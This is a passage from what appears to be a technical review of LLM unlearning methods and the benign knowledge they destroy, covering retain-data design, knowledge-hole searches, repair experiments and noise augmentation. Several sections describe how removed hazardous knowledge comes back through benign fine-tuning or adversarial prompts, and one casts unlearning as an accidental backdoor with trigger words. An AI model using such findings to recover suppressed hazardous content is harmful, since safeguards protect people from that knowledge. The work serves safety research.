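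Chang and Lee also claim that syntactically similar retain data protect the other two groups as well as any alternative. This holds for gradient ascent with a KL term, where such data gave the best scores on all three groups, but with a retain loss, entity data protected both entity and domain neighbours better. Even the best result in the table is a loss of about 30%, so choosing the right neighbours reduces the damage but does not come close to preventing it. Chang and Lee tested only facts about people, and they expect that hazardous and copyrighted content may need a different evaluation.

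### Predicting the damage from distance

A developer could also measure closeness numerically instead of using categories. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They unlearned each set separately, using three methods on two models, and recorded the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the forget set, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same topic and 2.4-fold on other topics. The order was the same for every model and method, although the two gentler methods raised perplexity on the forget set by at most 65%.

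On multiple-choice questions written from the passages, gradient ascent lowered accuracy by 9.3 points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on other topics. The order was the same as before, but by this measure accuracy fell almost as much on distant topics as on the same topic. A retain set of only close neighbours could therefore miss a good deal of damage, at least with a method as crude as gradient ascent.

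Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage before any unlearning takes place. For a forget set $f$ and an evaluation set $e$, their target is

$$\rho_{f,e}=\frac{\log\big(P_e^{\text{after}}/P_e^{\text{before}}\big)}{\log\big(P_f^{\text{after}}/P_f^{\text{before}}\big)},$$

where $P$ is perplexity. A value of 0 means no collateral damage, and 1 means that the evaluation set suffered as much as the forget set. The predictor works from 80 features of the two sets of text, such as passage length, variety of vocabulary and similarity of meaning. The most informative feature was the distance between the centres of the two sets in an embedding space, where passages with similar meanings lie close together.

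*PreUnlearn* tested three kinds of predictor on a topic absent from their training data, and the best one explained 58% to 89% of the variation, depending on the model and the unlearning method. Choosing the best of three after seeing the results inflates these figures. It is also unclear how well the audit ranks topics by risk, because for one of the gentler methods the paper reports rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 in one place and 0.59 in another, apparently for the same kind of test.

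The audit's predictor must be trained on about 90 completed unlearning runs for each model and method. This upfront work makes sense for someone who expects many deletion requests. Su and colleagues suggest adding retain data around the topics the audit flags, but they did not test whether this helps.

### Sampling the nearest examples more often

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, did use distance during training. Their adaptive neighbourhood sampling leaves the contents of the retain set alone and draws the examples nearest to the forget set more often. It first calculates

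$$d(x)=\sqrt{(h_x-\mu_f)^{\top}\Sigma_f^{-1}(h_x-\mu_f)},$$

where $h_x$ is the model's internal representation of a retain example $x$, and $\mu_f$ and $\Sigma_f$ are the mean and covariance of the forget set's representations. The covariance makes a difference count for less in directions where the forget set itself varies widely. After sorting the retain examples from nearest to farthest, the procedure gives each a weight

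$$w(x)=1+\beta\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\mathrm{rank}(x)}{\lceil\alpha|D_r|\rceil}\right)$$

and samples in proportion to it. Only the nearest fraction $\alpha$ receives extra weight. With $\beta=3$, training uses the nearest example almost four times as often as a distant one. Xu and colleagues calculate the distances once, before this training starts. On a subset that they tracked, the ranking barely changed during training.

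The sampling was tested as part of KARU, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards the model for refusing forget questions and answering retain questions. The test used RWKU, a benchmark for removing knowledge of famous people. Adding the sampling raised the score on neighbouring knowledge from 61.6 to 67.7 with one learning algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another. The overall forgetting score changed by at most half a point.

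The original model scored 87.6 on the same neighbouring knowledge, so about three quarters of the loss remained. The sampling also made the removed knowledge easier to extract with adversarial prompts. The score on those prompts, where lower is better, rose from 26.8 to 32.5 with the first algorithm and from 31.5 to 34.0 with the second. Xu and colleagues also found that raising $\beta$ too far weakens forgetting, a conflict that the gradient formula predicts.

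### Writing retain data for the boundary

Reweighting can't protect knowledge that has no counterpart in the retain set. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* instead introduces SUITE, a corpus written to cover the boundary between what a model should forget and what it should keep. Its four topics are the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship.

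For each topic, the researchers extracted 25 facts with a language model and checked them by hand. A direct question asks, for example, how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart. The reverse question asks which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. The indirect question asks how far into the flight "the disaster of January 1986" occurred, so the model must first identify the disaster. Indirect questions appear only in the test. Each question has 15 variants, and different language models wrote the variants for training and testing. A fact counts as forgotten only if none of its test questions elicits it.

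The benign questions fall into four groups:

- Semantic neighbours come in 16 tiers of decreasing closeness. Tier 0 covers the shuttle apart from the disaster, such as the year of its first flight. Later tiers move on to the Columbia disaster and then to other accidents and missions.
- Syntactic neighbours copy the form of a forget question, for example by asking how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres.
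- Lexical neighbours share a word, as in a question about the depth of the ocean trench called Challenger Deep.
- General questions have no connection with the topic.

The training set contains half of tiers 0 to 10, half of the syntactic and lexical questions and a third of the general ones. The test set contains the rest, plus all of tiers 11 to 15.

To find out what this coverage adds, the researchers also trained models on LKF\*, a reduced corpus with only direct forget questions and semantic neighbours from tiers 1 to 5. The tier 0 results are the best evidence that models lose what the retain set omits. After training on LKF\*, the researchers' own method, JensUn++, scored 43.2 on tiers 6 to 15, compared with 47.6 for the original model, but its tier 0 score fell from 44.0 to zero. RMU kept 44.8 on the distant tiers and also scored zero on tier 0. The retain data from tiers 1 to 5 protected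 knowledge farther from the disaster but not knowledge closer to it.

Single words also caused failures. Every model trained on LKF\* except the JensUn++ one gave a wrong or meaningless answer when asked which letter is the first to appear a second time in the word "Challenger". RMU broke down whenever the word had a capital letter but worked normally when it was all in lowercase.

The next table compares training on the two corpora for the Challenger topic, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. "Facts left" is the percentage of removed facts that could still be elicited with at least one test question, and "benign" is the average score on all retain questions. Before unlearning, these values were 100 and 51.1. PDU is a method based on constrained optimisation, and JensUn is the predecessor of JensUn++.

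| Method | LKF\*: facts left | LKF\*: benign | SUITE: facts left | SUITE: benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 16 | 23.8 | 4 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 96 | 40.8 | 12 | 39.8 |
| PDU | 92 | 39.5 | 36 | 46.8 |
| RMU | 100 | 46.9 | 100 | 49.8 |
| JensUn | 12 | 45.7 | 0 | 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 4 | 47.1 | 0 | 50.5 |

Better data improved gradient difference more than a change of method does in many papers. With it, gradient difference forgot more and recovered most of its benign score. NPO forgot far more facts with about the same damage, but its benign score did not improve. After RMU, at least one question could still elicit each fact. SUITE also adds reverse questions to the forget data, so the retain set does not explain all of the better forgetting. The comparison covers only one topic and one small model.

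### What JensUn++ adds

JensUn++ trains the model to answer forget questions with a refusal, such as "I am unable to verify this information", and to match the original model's output on retain questions. It measures both with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded, symmetric relative of the KL divergence. During training it sometimes places the beginning of the old answer before the refusal, so the model learns to stop even after it has started to reveal the fact. It also pairs each retain question with a forget question of the same kind, for instance two fill-in-the-blank items, so the model can't use the format to decide when to refuse.

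At the start, the model still matches the original on the retain set, so the retain gradient is tiny and the forget gradient would dominate. JensUn++ corrects for this by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_f\,\frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_f\|+\epsilon}\,\mathcal{L}_f+\lambda_r\,\mathcal{L}_r,$$

where $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the model's raw output scores and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant.

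In the main experiment, the researchers removed all four topics one after another. On Llama-3.2-3B, JensUn++ cut the share of facts remaining from 95% to 3%, while the benign average fell from 53.2 to 51.6. JensUn left 14% of the facts and scored 50.0 on benign questions. After JensUn, the model also answered 77% of forget questions with gibberish, which never happened with JensUn++. PDU kept slightly more benign knowledge, at 51.8, but left a third of the facts. On a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model, JensUn++ cut the share of facts remaining from 88% to 3% and the benign average from 53.1 to 50.1. When the researchers removed all four topics at once, 0% to 10% of the facts remained across three models, and JensUn++ also had the lowest shares remaining after later fine-tuning on the retain data.

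Most of the differences would not have shown up on MMLU. On Ministral, the model unlearned with gradient difference scored 65.6 on MMLU, slightly above the original model, but its benign average on SUITE fell from 53.1 to 39.9.

These results weaken the objection that close retain data must teach the removed content again, but they don't refute it for biology. Each item in SUITE is a separate fact, so a person can label the shuttle's first flight harmless and the time of the break-up harmful. Much dangerous virology is ordinary virology put to a particular use, so it is harder to divide this way.

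### Bringing in the close data after forgetting

Another way to limit the conflict is to leave the neighbours out until the model has forgotten. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, divide the retain set into an adjacent part, which is strongly related to the forget set, and a remote part. Their first stage raises the loss on the forget set while holding the loss on remote data at its original value. The second stage repairs the adjacent data with the update

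$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\big(\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adj}}-\mathrm{Proj}_V\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adj}}\big),$$

where $V$ is the space spanned by the gradients of the forget loss and the remote loss. Subtracting the projection removes the part of the repair that would change either loss.

This was not enough on its own, because the average forget loss stayed the same while the loss fell on forget examples resembling the adjacent data and rose on others. The model therefore began to classify many forget examples correctly again. To prevent this, Cheng and colleagues include in the protected forget loss a term that measures how far the whole distribution of losses has moved. The term is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i(a_i-b_i)^2$, where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the losses before and after the shift, each sorted by size.

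Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues took a network that sorted pictures into 20 broad classes and removed aquarium fish from the fish class. The other four kinds of fish were the adjacent data. Test accuracy fell from 90.0% to 2.3% on aquarium fish, from 80.0% to 78.2% on the other fish and from 85.3% to 81.1% on everything else. A competing method, DELETE, did slightly better on everything else (82.1%), but its accuracy on the other fish fell to 2.8%. Without the distance term, accuracy on the other fish was 87.0%, but accuracy on aquarium fish was more than ten points higher than with it, so part of the gain on the other fish came from weaker forgetting. Results were similar for dogs among mammals. On a harder task with celebrity faces, accuracy on the adjacent images fell from 89.9% to 75.1%.

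The only language experiment used RoBERTa to classify sentences as toxic or normal. The forget set held toxic comments about LGBTQ people that the training data had wrongly labelled normal, and the adjacent data held harmless comments about the same group. After unlearning, accuracy on the adjacent test sentences fell from 95.5% to 85.9%. The best competing method reached 83.9%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, so the two-stage method had lost most of the advantage it showed with fish. It is still unknown whether the two stages would work on a model that writes answers.

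### When nobody can list the neighbours

One objection to all these defences is that nobody can list everything adjacent to a subject like virology. Cheng and colleagues took the adjacent set from class labels, but a corpus of scientific papers has no such labels.

Some indirect evidence suggests that rough labels are good enough. For SUITE, a language model proposed the tiers and people corrected them, so the tiers only approximate what is close inside each of the three models tested. JensUn++ still worked on all three. Xu and colleagues used distances instead of neighbour labels and recovered about a quarter of the loss. But neither experiment included deliberately mislabelled neighbours to measure how much error a defence can tolerate.

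SUITE's held-out tiers 11 to 15 show how far protection spreads beyond the tiers used in training. After the four topics were unlearned, JensUn++ lost 2.6 points on the held-out tiers with Llama and 5.8 with Ministral. Gradient difference, with the same retain data, lost 10.2 and 20.2, so how far protection spreads depends heavily on the method. These tiers are the easy case, since they are farther from the forget set than the training tiers. Leaving out retain data closer to the forget set is more worrying, given what happened to tier 0 under LKF\*.

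Retrieval could replace part of the list. Unlearning often begins with a single bad output, when the developer has neither a forget set nor a retain set. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (2026) proposes an algorithm, RASLIK, that searches for both. It relies on influence, an estimate of how much training on one example changes the model's behaviour on another, and uses hashing to avoid comparing every pair. The paper reports a better balance of forgetting and retention than deterministic search, across several models and unlearning methods. Influence is a sensible criterion because it is close to the gradient product that determines the damage. But retrieval can only return text in the corpus, and a passage with a high influence score may still be harmful. To find the remaining gaps, a developer can unlearn first, search the resulting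 model for failures and add those to the retain set.

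## Searching for lost benign knowledge and training on it

Searching an unlearned model for failures and training on them is adversarial training on the benign side. The search picks the benign question that the model answers worst, and the forget term stays in place during the training:

$$\min_\theta\Big[\mathcal{L}_f(\theta)+\lambda\max_{q\in Q}\ell(a_q\mid q;\theta)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the forget loss, $Q$ is a large set of benign questions, and $a_q$ is a good answer to question $q$, which the original model can usually give. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) built such a search and tried two ways of training on what it found.

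### How the search works

Ko and colleagues define a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well, that the unlearned model answers badly, and that cannot be answered from the information in the forget set. The last condition prevents successful forgetting from being counted as damage.

A language model picked keywords from each forget example and wrote harmless questions around them, to find benign knowledge lost near the removed content. If a harmful text explains how to mix two chemicals, the new questions might be about mixing ingredients in a kitchen or about ordinary uses of one of the chemicals. Every unlearned model is tested on the same adjacent prompts, so the prompts aren't chosen because a model fails on them.

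A separate search uses reinforcement learning to find what Ko and colleagues call latent holes, which can lie anywhere. A second language model, Llama-2-7B, turns seed prompts into new questions. The seeds are the adjacent prompts plus questions based on the retain set, which encourage the search to explore other topics. The unlearned model answers each new question $q$ with a response $r$, and GPT-4o mini judges the pair. The reward is

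$$J(q,r)=\mathbf{1}[q\text{ valid}]\;\big(10\cdot\mathbf{1}[r\text{ gibberish}]+c(q,r)\cdot\mathbf{1}[r\text{ not gibberish}]\big),$$

where $c$ runs from 0 to 9 and is higher for worse answers. An invalid question earns nothing, so the question-writing model can't succeed by producing nonsense. The full objective for its policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(q,r)+\lambda_{ng}N_{ng}(q)+\lambda_sN_s(q)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\lambda_{en}H(\pi).$$

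The terms $N_{ng}$ and $N_s$ reward questions that differ in wording and in meaning. The KL term keeps the policy close to a reference model, and the entropy $H$ encourages it to keep exploring. Ko and colleagues collected every question that earned the full reward of 10 at any point during this training.

GPT-4o mini then removed invalid questions and any that a forget example could help to answer. The researchers next deleted near-duplicates and cut the list to a subset about as varied as the adjacent prompts. For three of the four unlearning methods, 84% to 89% of the latent questions passed the GPT-4o mini filter. For RMU, only 359 of 1,627 passed, and 75 remained after the later steps. Ko and colleagues attribute this to the forget set, which for RMU consists of biology papers full of harmless text. Taken literally, that forget set covers most of the knowledge that seemed to have been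 lost by mistake.

### Results for four methods

Ko and colleagues tested RMU using the unlearned Zephyr-7B model that Li and colleagues had released, with 200 samples from the WMDP biology corpus as the forget set. They ran the other three methods, GAKL, NPOGD and LLMU, on Mistral-7B-Instruct. For these, the forget set was 50 harmful examples from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, about subjects such as drug abuse and weapons, and the retain set was 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. GAKL is gradient ascent with a KL retain term, and NPOGD is NPO with a retain loss. LLMU combines gradient ascent, a retain loss and training on the harmful prompts paired with random, irrelevant answers.

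Training with these three methods continued until the harm score, the fraction of answers to the 50 forget prompts that GPT-4o classifies as harmful, reached zero. In the table, quality is scored from 1 to 10, and the percentages are the share of prompts on which the unlearned model scored 1. MT-Bench is a general test of written answers, also scored out of 10.

| Method | Adjacent quality, before → after | Lowest score | Latent quality, before → after | Lowest score | MT-Bench | MMLU |
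|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 7.26 → 3.45 | 38.5% | 5.88 → 1.13 | 89.4% | 6.70 → 5.08 | 53.5 → 51.2 |
| GAKL | 7.26 → 2.26 | 75.2% | 6.10 → 1.13 | 89.4% | 6.70 → 5.49 | 53.5 → 51.6 |
| NPOGD | 7.26 → 3.66 | 31.7% | 6.22 → 1.19 | 82.3% | 6.70 → 6.04 | 53.5 → 53.6 |
| RMU | 7.85 → 4.50 | 45.7% | 7.75 → 1.04 | 98.7% | 7.26 → 6.96 | 58.5 → 57.4 |

The adjacent results are more worrying than the latent ones. The adjacent prompts were not chosen for the model's failure on them, yet the RMU model gave worthless answers to almost half, after losing about one point on MMLU. The failure rate near 100% on the latent questions is expected, because the search kept only questions that had already drawn gibberish from the unlearned model. The latent results confirm that hundreds of such questions exist, but not how often a user would encounter one.

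Some latent questions also fit the definition only loosely. Neither the reward nor the filter checks that the original model answers well, and its answers on the three Mistral sets had an average quality of only about 6. One published question is about what makes the model feel most alive, which has little to do with knowledge.

MT-Bench detected part of the damage. LLMU lost almost a quarter of its MT-Bench score but only 2.3 points on MMLU, another sign of how much multiple-choice tests can miss.

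The unlearning methods fail in different ways on benign questions. The LLMU model writes a fluent sentence about raw fish when asked how to keep teeth healthy, as one might expect after training on mismatched answers. The GAKL model repeats the word "here" when asked whether a mushroom is edible. The RMU model produces disconnected fragments when asked how virology relates to other sciences.

The latent questions also covered cooking, folklore, entertainment and law for the three Mistral models, but stayed on viruses, vaccines and diagnostics for RMU, even though the seeds included questions from general Wikipedia text. RMU's damage therefore seems concentrated around the removed field, while methods that lower output probabilities also leave gaps in unrelated subjects.

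### Repairing the model afterwards

Ko and colleagues tried both repairs on LLMU only. In the one-shot repair, they fine-tuned the unlearned model on the 161 adjacent prompts and the latent prompts already found, with no forget term. One version used ordinary training (gradient descent), and the other used a KL objective. They then ran the search again on the repaired model.

| Model | Harm score | Adjacent quality | Latent prompts used in the repair | Latent prompts found afterwards |
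|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 0.00 | 3.45 (38.5% lowest) | – | 1.13 (89.4%) |
| Repaired with gradient descent | 0.10 | 7.49 (0%) | 5.00 (10.6%) | 1.46 (65.5%) |
| Repaired with KL | 0.90 | 7.23 (0%) | 5.85 (0%) | 2.25 (15.0%) |

Both versions restored the adjacent answers, but gradient descent also brought back 5 of 50 harmful answers, and KL brought back 45 of 50. This resembles benign relearning, because the repair data had passed a filter meant to exclude removed content.

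The KL version came very close to restoring the original model, with quality scores of 7.23 and 5.85 compared with the original's 7.26 and 5.88. The new search was also much less successful against it, since only 15% of the questions it found got the lowest score. If the KL objective copied the original model's full output probabilities, as is usual, it passed on far more information about that model than the text of a single good answer would. A few hundred harmless prompts were apparently enough to undo most of the unlearning.

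The iterative repair keeps the forget term. Ko and colleagues replaced most of the retain set with 600 latent prompts, 100 adjacent prompts and 117 TruthfulQA questions, and ran unlearning again. They then searched the new model for lost benign knowledge and updated the latent prompts for the next round.

| Round | Harm score | Adjacent quality | New latent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU, no repair | 0.0 | 3.45 (38.5% lowest) | 1.13 (89.4%) |
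| 1 | 0.0 | 6.15 (8.1%) | 1.14 (87.1%) |
| 2 | 0.0 | 2.45 (65.2%) | 1.06 (94.9%) |
| 3 | 0.0 | 4.66 (27.6%) | 1.09 (91.7%) |

Even the prompts in the retain set were poorly protected. After the first round, quality on the 600 latent prompts had risen only from 1.11 to 2.25, and 62% of them still received the lowest score.

Ko and colleagues conclude that restoring lost knowledge either revives harmful content or creates new gaps, which they call an "onion effect". They recommend predicting which benign knowledge is at risk before unlearning, and Su and colleagues later attempted this with their audit.

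### Simpler explanations for the repair results

The conclusion may be right, but these experiments support it only weakly. They cover one unlearning method, one model and a forget set of 50 examples. Each harmful answer moves the harm score by 0.02, and a score of zero on 50 prompts is compatible with a true rate of harmful answers of up to about 6%. The score also uses only the forget prompts, so it doesn't measure whether a reworded request would succeed.

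The iterative harm score is zero in every round because Ko and colleagues stopped training each model at the point where it reached zero. This stopping rule may also explain much of the swing in adjacent quality. They published scores for the original LLMU run at three points:

| Training step | Harm score | Adjacent quality | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.54 | 7.16 | 6.50 |
| 600 | 0.04 | 7.01 | 6.32 |
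| 740 | 0.00 | 3.45 | 5.08 |

At step 600, only two of the 50 answers were still harmful and adjacent quality was almost intact. Eliminating the last two harmful answers took another 140 steps and halved adjacent quality. When quality falls this steeply, reaching a harm score of zero slightly later can mean a quality score of 2 instead of 6. The repaired retain set may therefore have had little effect on the score.

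Stopping at step 600 also compares well with the one-shot repair by gradient descent. It needs no search or repair and leaves fewer harmful answers (0.04 against 0.10), though adjacent quality is slightly lower (7.01 against 7.49). The repaired model's 7.49 was measured on prompts it had trained on, while the model at step 600 had not trained on them. The search still found gaps in benign knowledge at step 600, but because it selects for failure, it would probably find some in most models.

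In another experiment, Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU with three random seeds, this time updating all of the model's weights instead of a small set of added ones. Adjacent quality fell from 7.33 to an average of 5.24, with a standard deviation of 2.05. If the iterative runs vary as much, random seeds alone could explain the differences between the scores of 6.15, 2.45 and 4.66.

Training on the test prompts does not explain the improvement in the first iterative round. The retain set contained 100 of the 161 adjacent prompts, and answer quality on those 100 rose from 3.41 to 6.09. The averages for all 161 imply that quality on the other 61 rose from about 3.5 to 6.2, if both sets of scores describe the same model. Either the protection spread fully to questions the model hadn't trained on, or this run happened to stop before the steep drop. The second explanation is more likely, because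 quality fell in the second round even though the adjacent prompts were still in the retain set.

The new latent prompts also don't show whether failures are becoming rarer. They score close to 1 after every round, but they would do so as long as the search could find a few hundred failures. A better measure would be how many questions the search had to try for each failure it found. That number would rise from round to round if failures were becoming rarer.

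Three rounds are also very few. Ordinary adversarial training repeats the search after every small update, so the model changes little between attacks. Ko and colleagues ran a whole unlearning procedure between searches, which gave the model plenty of time to lose other benign knowledge. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence about a method that alternates between searching and unlearning hundreds of times, though running the search and the judge model that often would take a lot of compute.

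### A different repair for models that read images

No later study appears to have repeated either repair. In the closest follow-up, *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models*, You, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for holes in two models that take images as well as text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The forget set was 6,128 unsafe questions about images. They built tasks about subjects such as cooking or gardening, using either the outline of a harmful answer, such as a step-by-step solution, or a harmless phrase from it, such as "fill A with B". These tasks share the form of the removed content but not its subject, much like the syntactically similar questions that Chang and Lee found most vulnerable.

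On LLaVA, RMU cut the success rate of harmful requests from 65% to zero. The model's score on MM-Vet, a general test of image understanding, rose slightly from 23.8 to 25.3, but its answer quality on the new tasks fell from 7.17 to 1.47 out of 10. Training the model to refuse left quality at 3.96, partly because it refused almost a third of these harmless tasks. Losses of benign abilities therefore also occur outside text models, and methods other than Ko and colleagues' can find them.

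You and colleagues' repair, SPAR, doesn't search for holes. It tries to stop the forget loss from acting on general language patterns in the first place. A separate reference model, fine-tuned on the retain set and then frozen, reads the harmful answer, and a singular value decomposition extracts the $k$ directions along which its activations are strongest. You and colleagues assume that these directions carry grammar and general structure. With $H$ for the activations of the model being unlearned, one row per token, they calculate the forget loss on

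$$H_s=H-\sum_{r=1}^{k}\mathrm{diag}(w^{r})\,H\,v_r v_r^{\top},$$

where $v_r$ is one of the directions and $w^r$ measures how strongly each token points along it. SPAR also hides the content words of the harmful answer, replaces the image with a blank one, and trains the model to predict the remaining words. A retain loss completes the objective.

This worked very well on LLaVA, where no harmful requests succeeded and quality was 7.07. On Qwen, quality was also almost unchanged, at 7.16, but the success rate of harmful requests rose from 17% in the starting model to 80% in the repaired one. You and colleagues suggest that Qwen, which already refused most harmful requests, had refusals among its strongest patterns, so SPAR protected the refusal wording from the forget loss while strengthening the outline of a compliant answer. They also blame Qwen's narrower activations, which may not separate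 structure from content cleanly.

The success on LLaVA depended on details of the training setup. Halving the weight of the forget loss raised the success rate of harmful requests from zero to 73%. Using real images instead of blank ones raised it to 71%, as did taking the directions from the model being trained instead of the frozen one. The quality of benign answers stayed near 7.1 in all three cases, so a developer who checked only those answers would not have noticed that the unlearning had failed.

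### Adding noise instead of searching

Perturbing benign data at random takes much less compute. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* bases this approach on an account of why a single word can break an unlearned model. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds training examples that contain a trigger, such as an odd phrase, and labels them with the output they want. The trained model behaves normally until the trigger appears. According to the paper, unlearning accidentally does the same thing. RMU trains the model to map text from the forget set to the random vector $c\mathbf{u}$, so the words of that text become triggers and the random vector becomes their label. A benign question containing "SARS-CoV-2" then triggers the response meant for hazardous text.

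This account predicts that a larger constant $c$ makes RMU more fragile, and in the experiments accuracy on perturbed MMLU fell as $c$ grew. It also fits the concentration of RMU's knowledge holes around virology, the chlorophyll failure that Ling and colleagues reported, and the model in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that broke down on "Challenger" but not on "challenger". It explains less about GAKL and NPOGD, whose holes include questions about mushrooms and butterflies.

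If forgetting plants a backdoor, the retain term can serve as the defence. Random noise augmentation (RNA) strengthens it by adding noise to the original model's activations on retain data, at one chosen layer, before the unlearned model learns to match them. For RMU, the retain term becomes

$$\big\|M_\theta(t)-\big(M_0(t)+\boldsymbol{\delta}\big)\big\|_2^2,\qquad \boldsymbol{\delta}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\nu I).$$

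The noise is independent of the text and needs no extra pass through the model. For methods that work on output probabilities, the noise travels through the remaining layers and changes the target probabilities.

The theory behind RNA is less convincing than its results. It treats the effect of a forget word as small random noise with variance $\eta$ and gives an approximate probability that the added noise cancels the harm:

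$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\left[\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\left(1+\frac{\|g'\|}{\|g\|}\right)^{-1}\right]$$

Here $g$ and $g'$ are the gradients of the loss with respect to the activations, without and with the forget word respectively. The probability is about 35% when the noise levels and gradients are equal, and it can never exceed one half. Treating the disturbance as random noise centred on zero also fits poorly with the trigger account, in which the word should push activations in one direction.

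The theory also assumes that the finished RNA model has noisy activations. Expanding the square in RMU's retain term casts doubt on this, because the term averaged over the noise equals the ordinary one plus a constant, so the same weights minimise both. Any benefit for RMU must come from the randomness that the noise adds to individual training steps.

The benefit is still substantial. The experiments used Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The scores below are accuracies for Zephyr, which scored 54.4% on WMDP and 59.8% on perturbed MMLU before unlearning. Weight decay, which shrinks large weights, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, are standard ways to prevent overfitting. SimNPO is a version of NPO without the comparison to the original model. The MSE retain term penalises squared differences in log-probability.

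| Method | WMDP | WMDP with RNA | Perturbed MMLU | With weight decay | With dropout | With RNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.2 | 29.8 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 49.4 | 52.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 28.6 | 30.0 | 43.3 | 39.2 | 40.4 | 56.6 |
| NPO with KL | 27.2 | 27.7 | 29.4 | 24.8 | 30.5 | 48.0 |
| DPO with MSE | 25.9 | 29.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 | 27.8 | 56.0 |
| SimNPO with KL | 26.8 | 27.6 | 33.3 | 45.4 | 34.7 | 41.9 |

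RNA raised accuracy on perturbed MMLU for all nine methods in the full comparison and changed accuracy on ordinary MMLU by less than one point. The gains range from about 3 points for NPO with MSE to 31 for DPO with MSE. Weight decay did better than RNA for SimNPO with KL. Adding more noise raises accuracy on perturbed MMLU up to a point, then lowers it.

Forgetting became slightly weaker in all nine cases, by 0.5 to 3.3 points on WMDP. Models trained with RNA also relearned the removed knowledge faster when fine-tuned on 5 to 1,000 examples from the forget set. The researchers suggest that the noise smooths the loss around benign activations, which makes later training easier, including training that restores hazardous knowledge. They also say that RNA only makes the trigger less distinct and does not erase hazardous knowledge any more than ordinary unlearning does.

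Perturbed MMLU is a narrow test for such a method because it inserts one known term into a wrong answer option. Nobody appears to have tested RNA on Ko and colleagues' adjacent prompts, which ask for written answers about the removed field. The comparison would be straightforward because both groups used RMU on Zephyr-7B. It would show whether noise protects knowledge of virology or only keeps virology words from disrupting answers to other questions.

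### Calculating the perturbation

Between random noise and a full search lies the option of calculating a useful perturbation from the model's gradients. Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, tested one such method on image classifiers. Deep Perturbation Learning (DPL) uses an influence estimate to decide how the weights should move, then changes the pixels of a training image so that a step on this image moves them that way. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the change is

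$$\delta_x=\nabla_x\big\langle\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;x,y),\,-v\big\rangle,\qquad v=H^{-1}g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss on a chosen set of images and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss (the Hessian), slightly adjusted so that it can be inverted. The direction is the best small change for a single training step, under several approximations. Nothing guarantees that it still helps after many steps.

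Wu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and removed 5,000 random training images. To test whether DPL protects benign performance, they continued training a network already partly unlearned by an existing adversarial method, adding a small loss on retain images. They ran two versions that differed only in whether DPL perturbed those images, so any difference in results had to come from the perturbation.

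The criteria were fixed in advance: accuracy on retained and test images must not fall, at least one of the two must rise, and the model's confidence on the removed images must be no further from that of a retrained reference. DPL met these criteria for one of three random seeds. For another seed, it raised test accuracy by 0.03 points, lowered accuracy on retained images by 0.02 points and took 58 seconds to calculate. For the last seed, it raised both accuracies by about 1.4 points but moved the confidence measure 2.1 points further from the reference. A developer interested only in benign accuracy might accept that result, but the results varied across the three seeds, so DPL showed no reliable gain over plain retain data.

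DPL also failed for all three seeds when used to cause forgetting directly. It never beat both of the simpler alternatives as a starting point for finding adversarial images, and it took longer. Nor did it show an advantage as protection in a single run with a VGG-19 network on Tiny ImageNet, a larger image set.

It is unclear whether this would transfer to language models. Deleting random images from CIFAR-10 doesn't remove a body of knowledge such as virology, so there is no neighbouring knowledge, such as the rest of biology, to protect. A network retrained without the 5,000 images still classifies about 95% of them correctly. Wu and colleagues also found that DPL's public code calculated the pixel changes on randomly cropped and flipped images but applied them to the originals, and that its changes to the labels were so small that they were lost to rounding. They corrected the pixel changes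 before the tests, but the errors show that a perturbation method can easily appear to work for reasons unrelated to the perturbation.

Ko and colleagues' iterative repair lacks a control like the one Wu and colleagues used. Its retain set contains known failures, but it also differs from the original set in topic and question style. An extra run with 600 ordinary benign questions in place of the 600 that the search found would have shown whether the search was worth doing.

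## Adversarial training against recovery and its cost to benign knowledge

When Ko and colleagues repaired an unlearned model with a few hundred harmless prompts, up to 45 of 50 harmful answers came back. The unlearning may have only suppressed those answers, so that almost any further training could release them. In that case, a developer should make the unlearning withstand attacks before repairing the model. The repair could then restore benign knowledge without also restoring the harmful answers.

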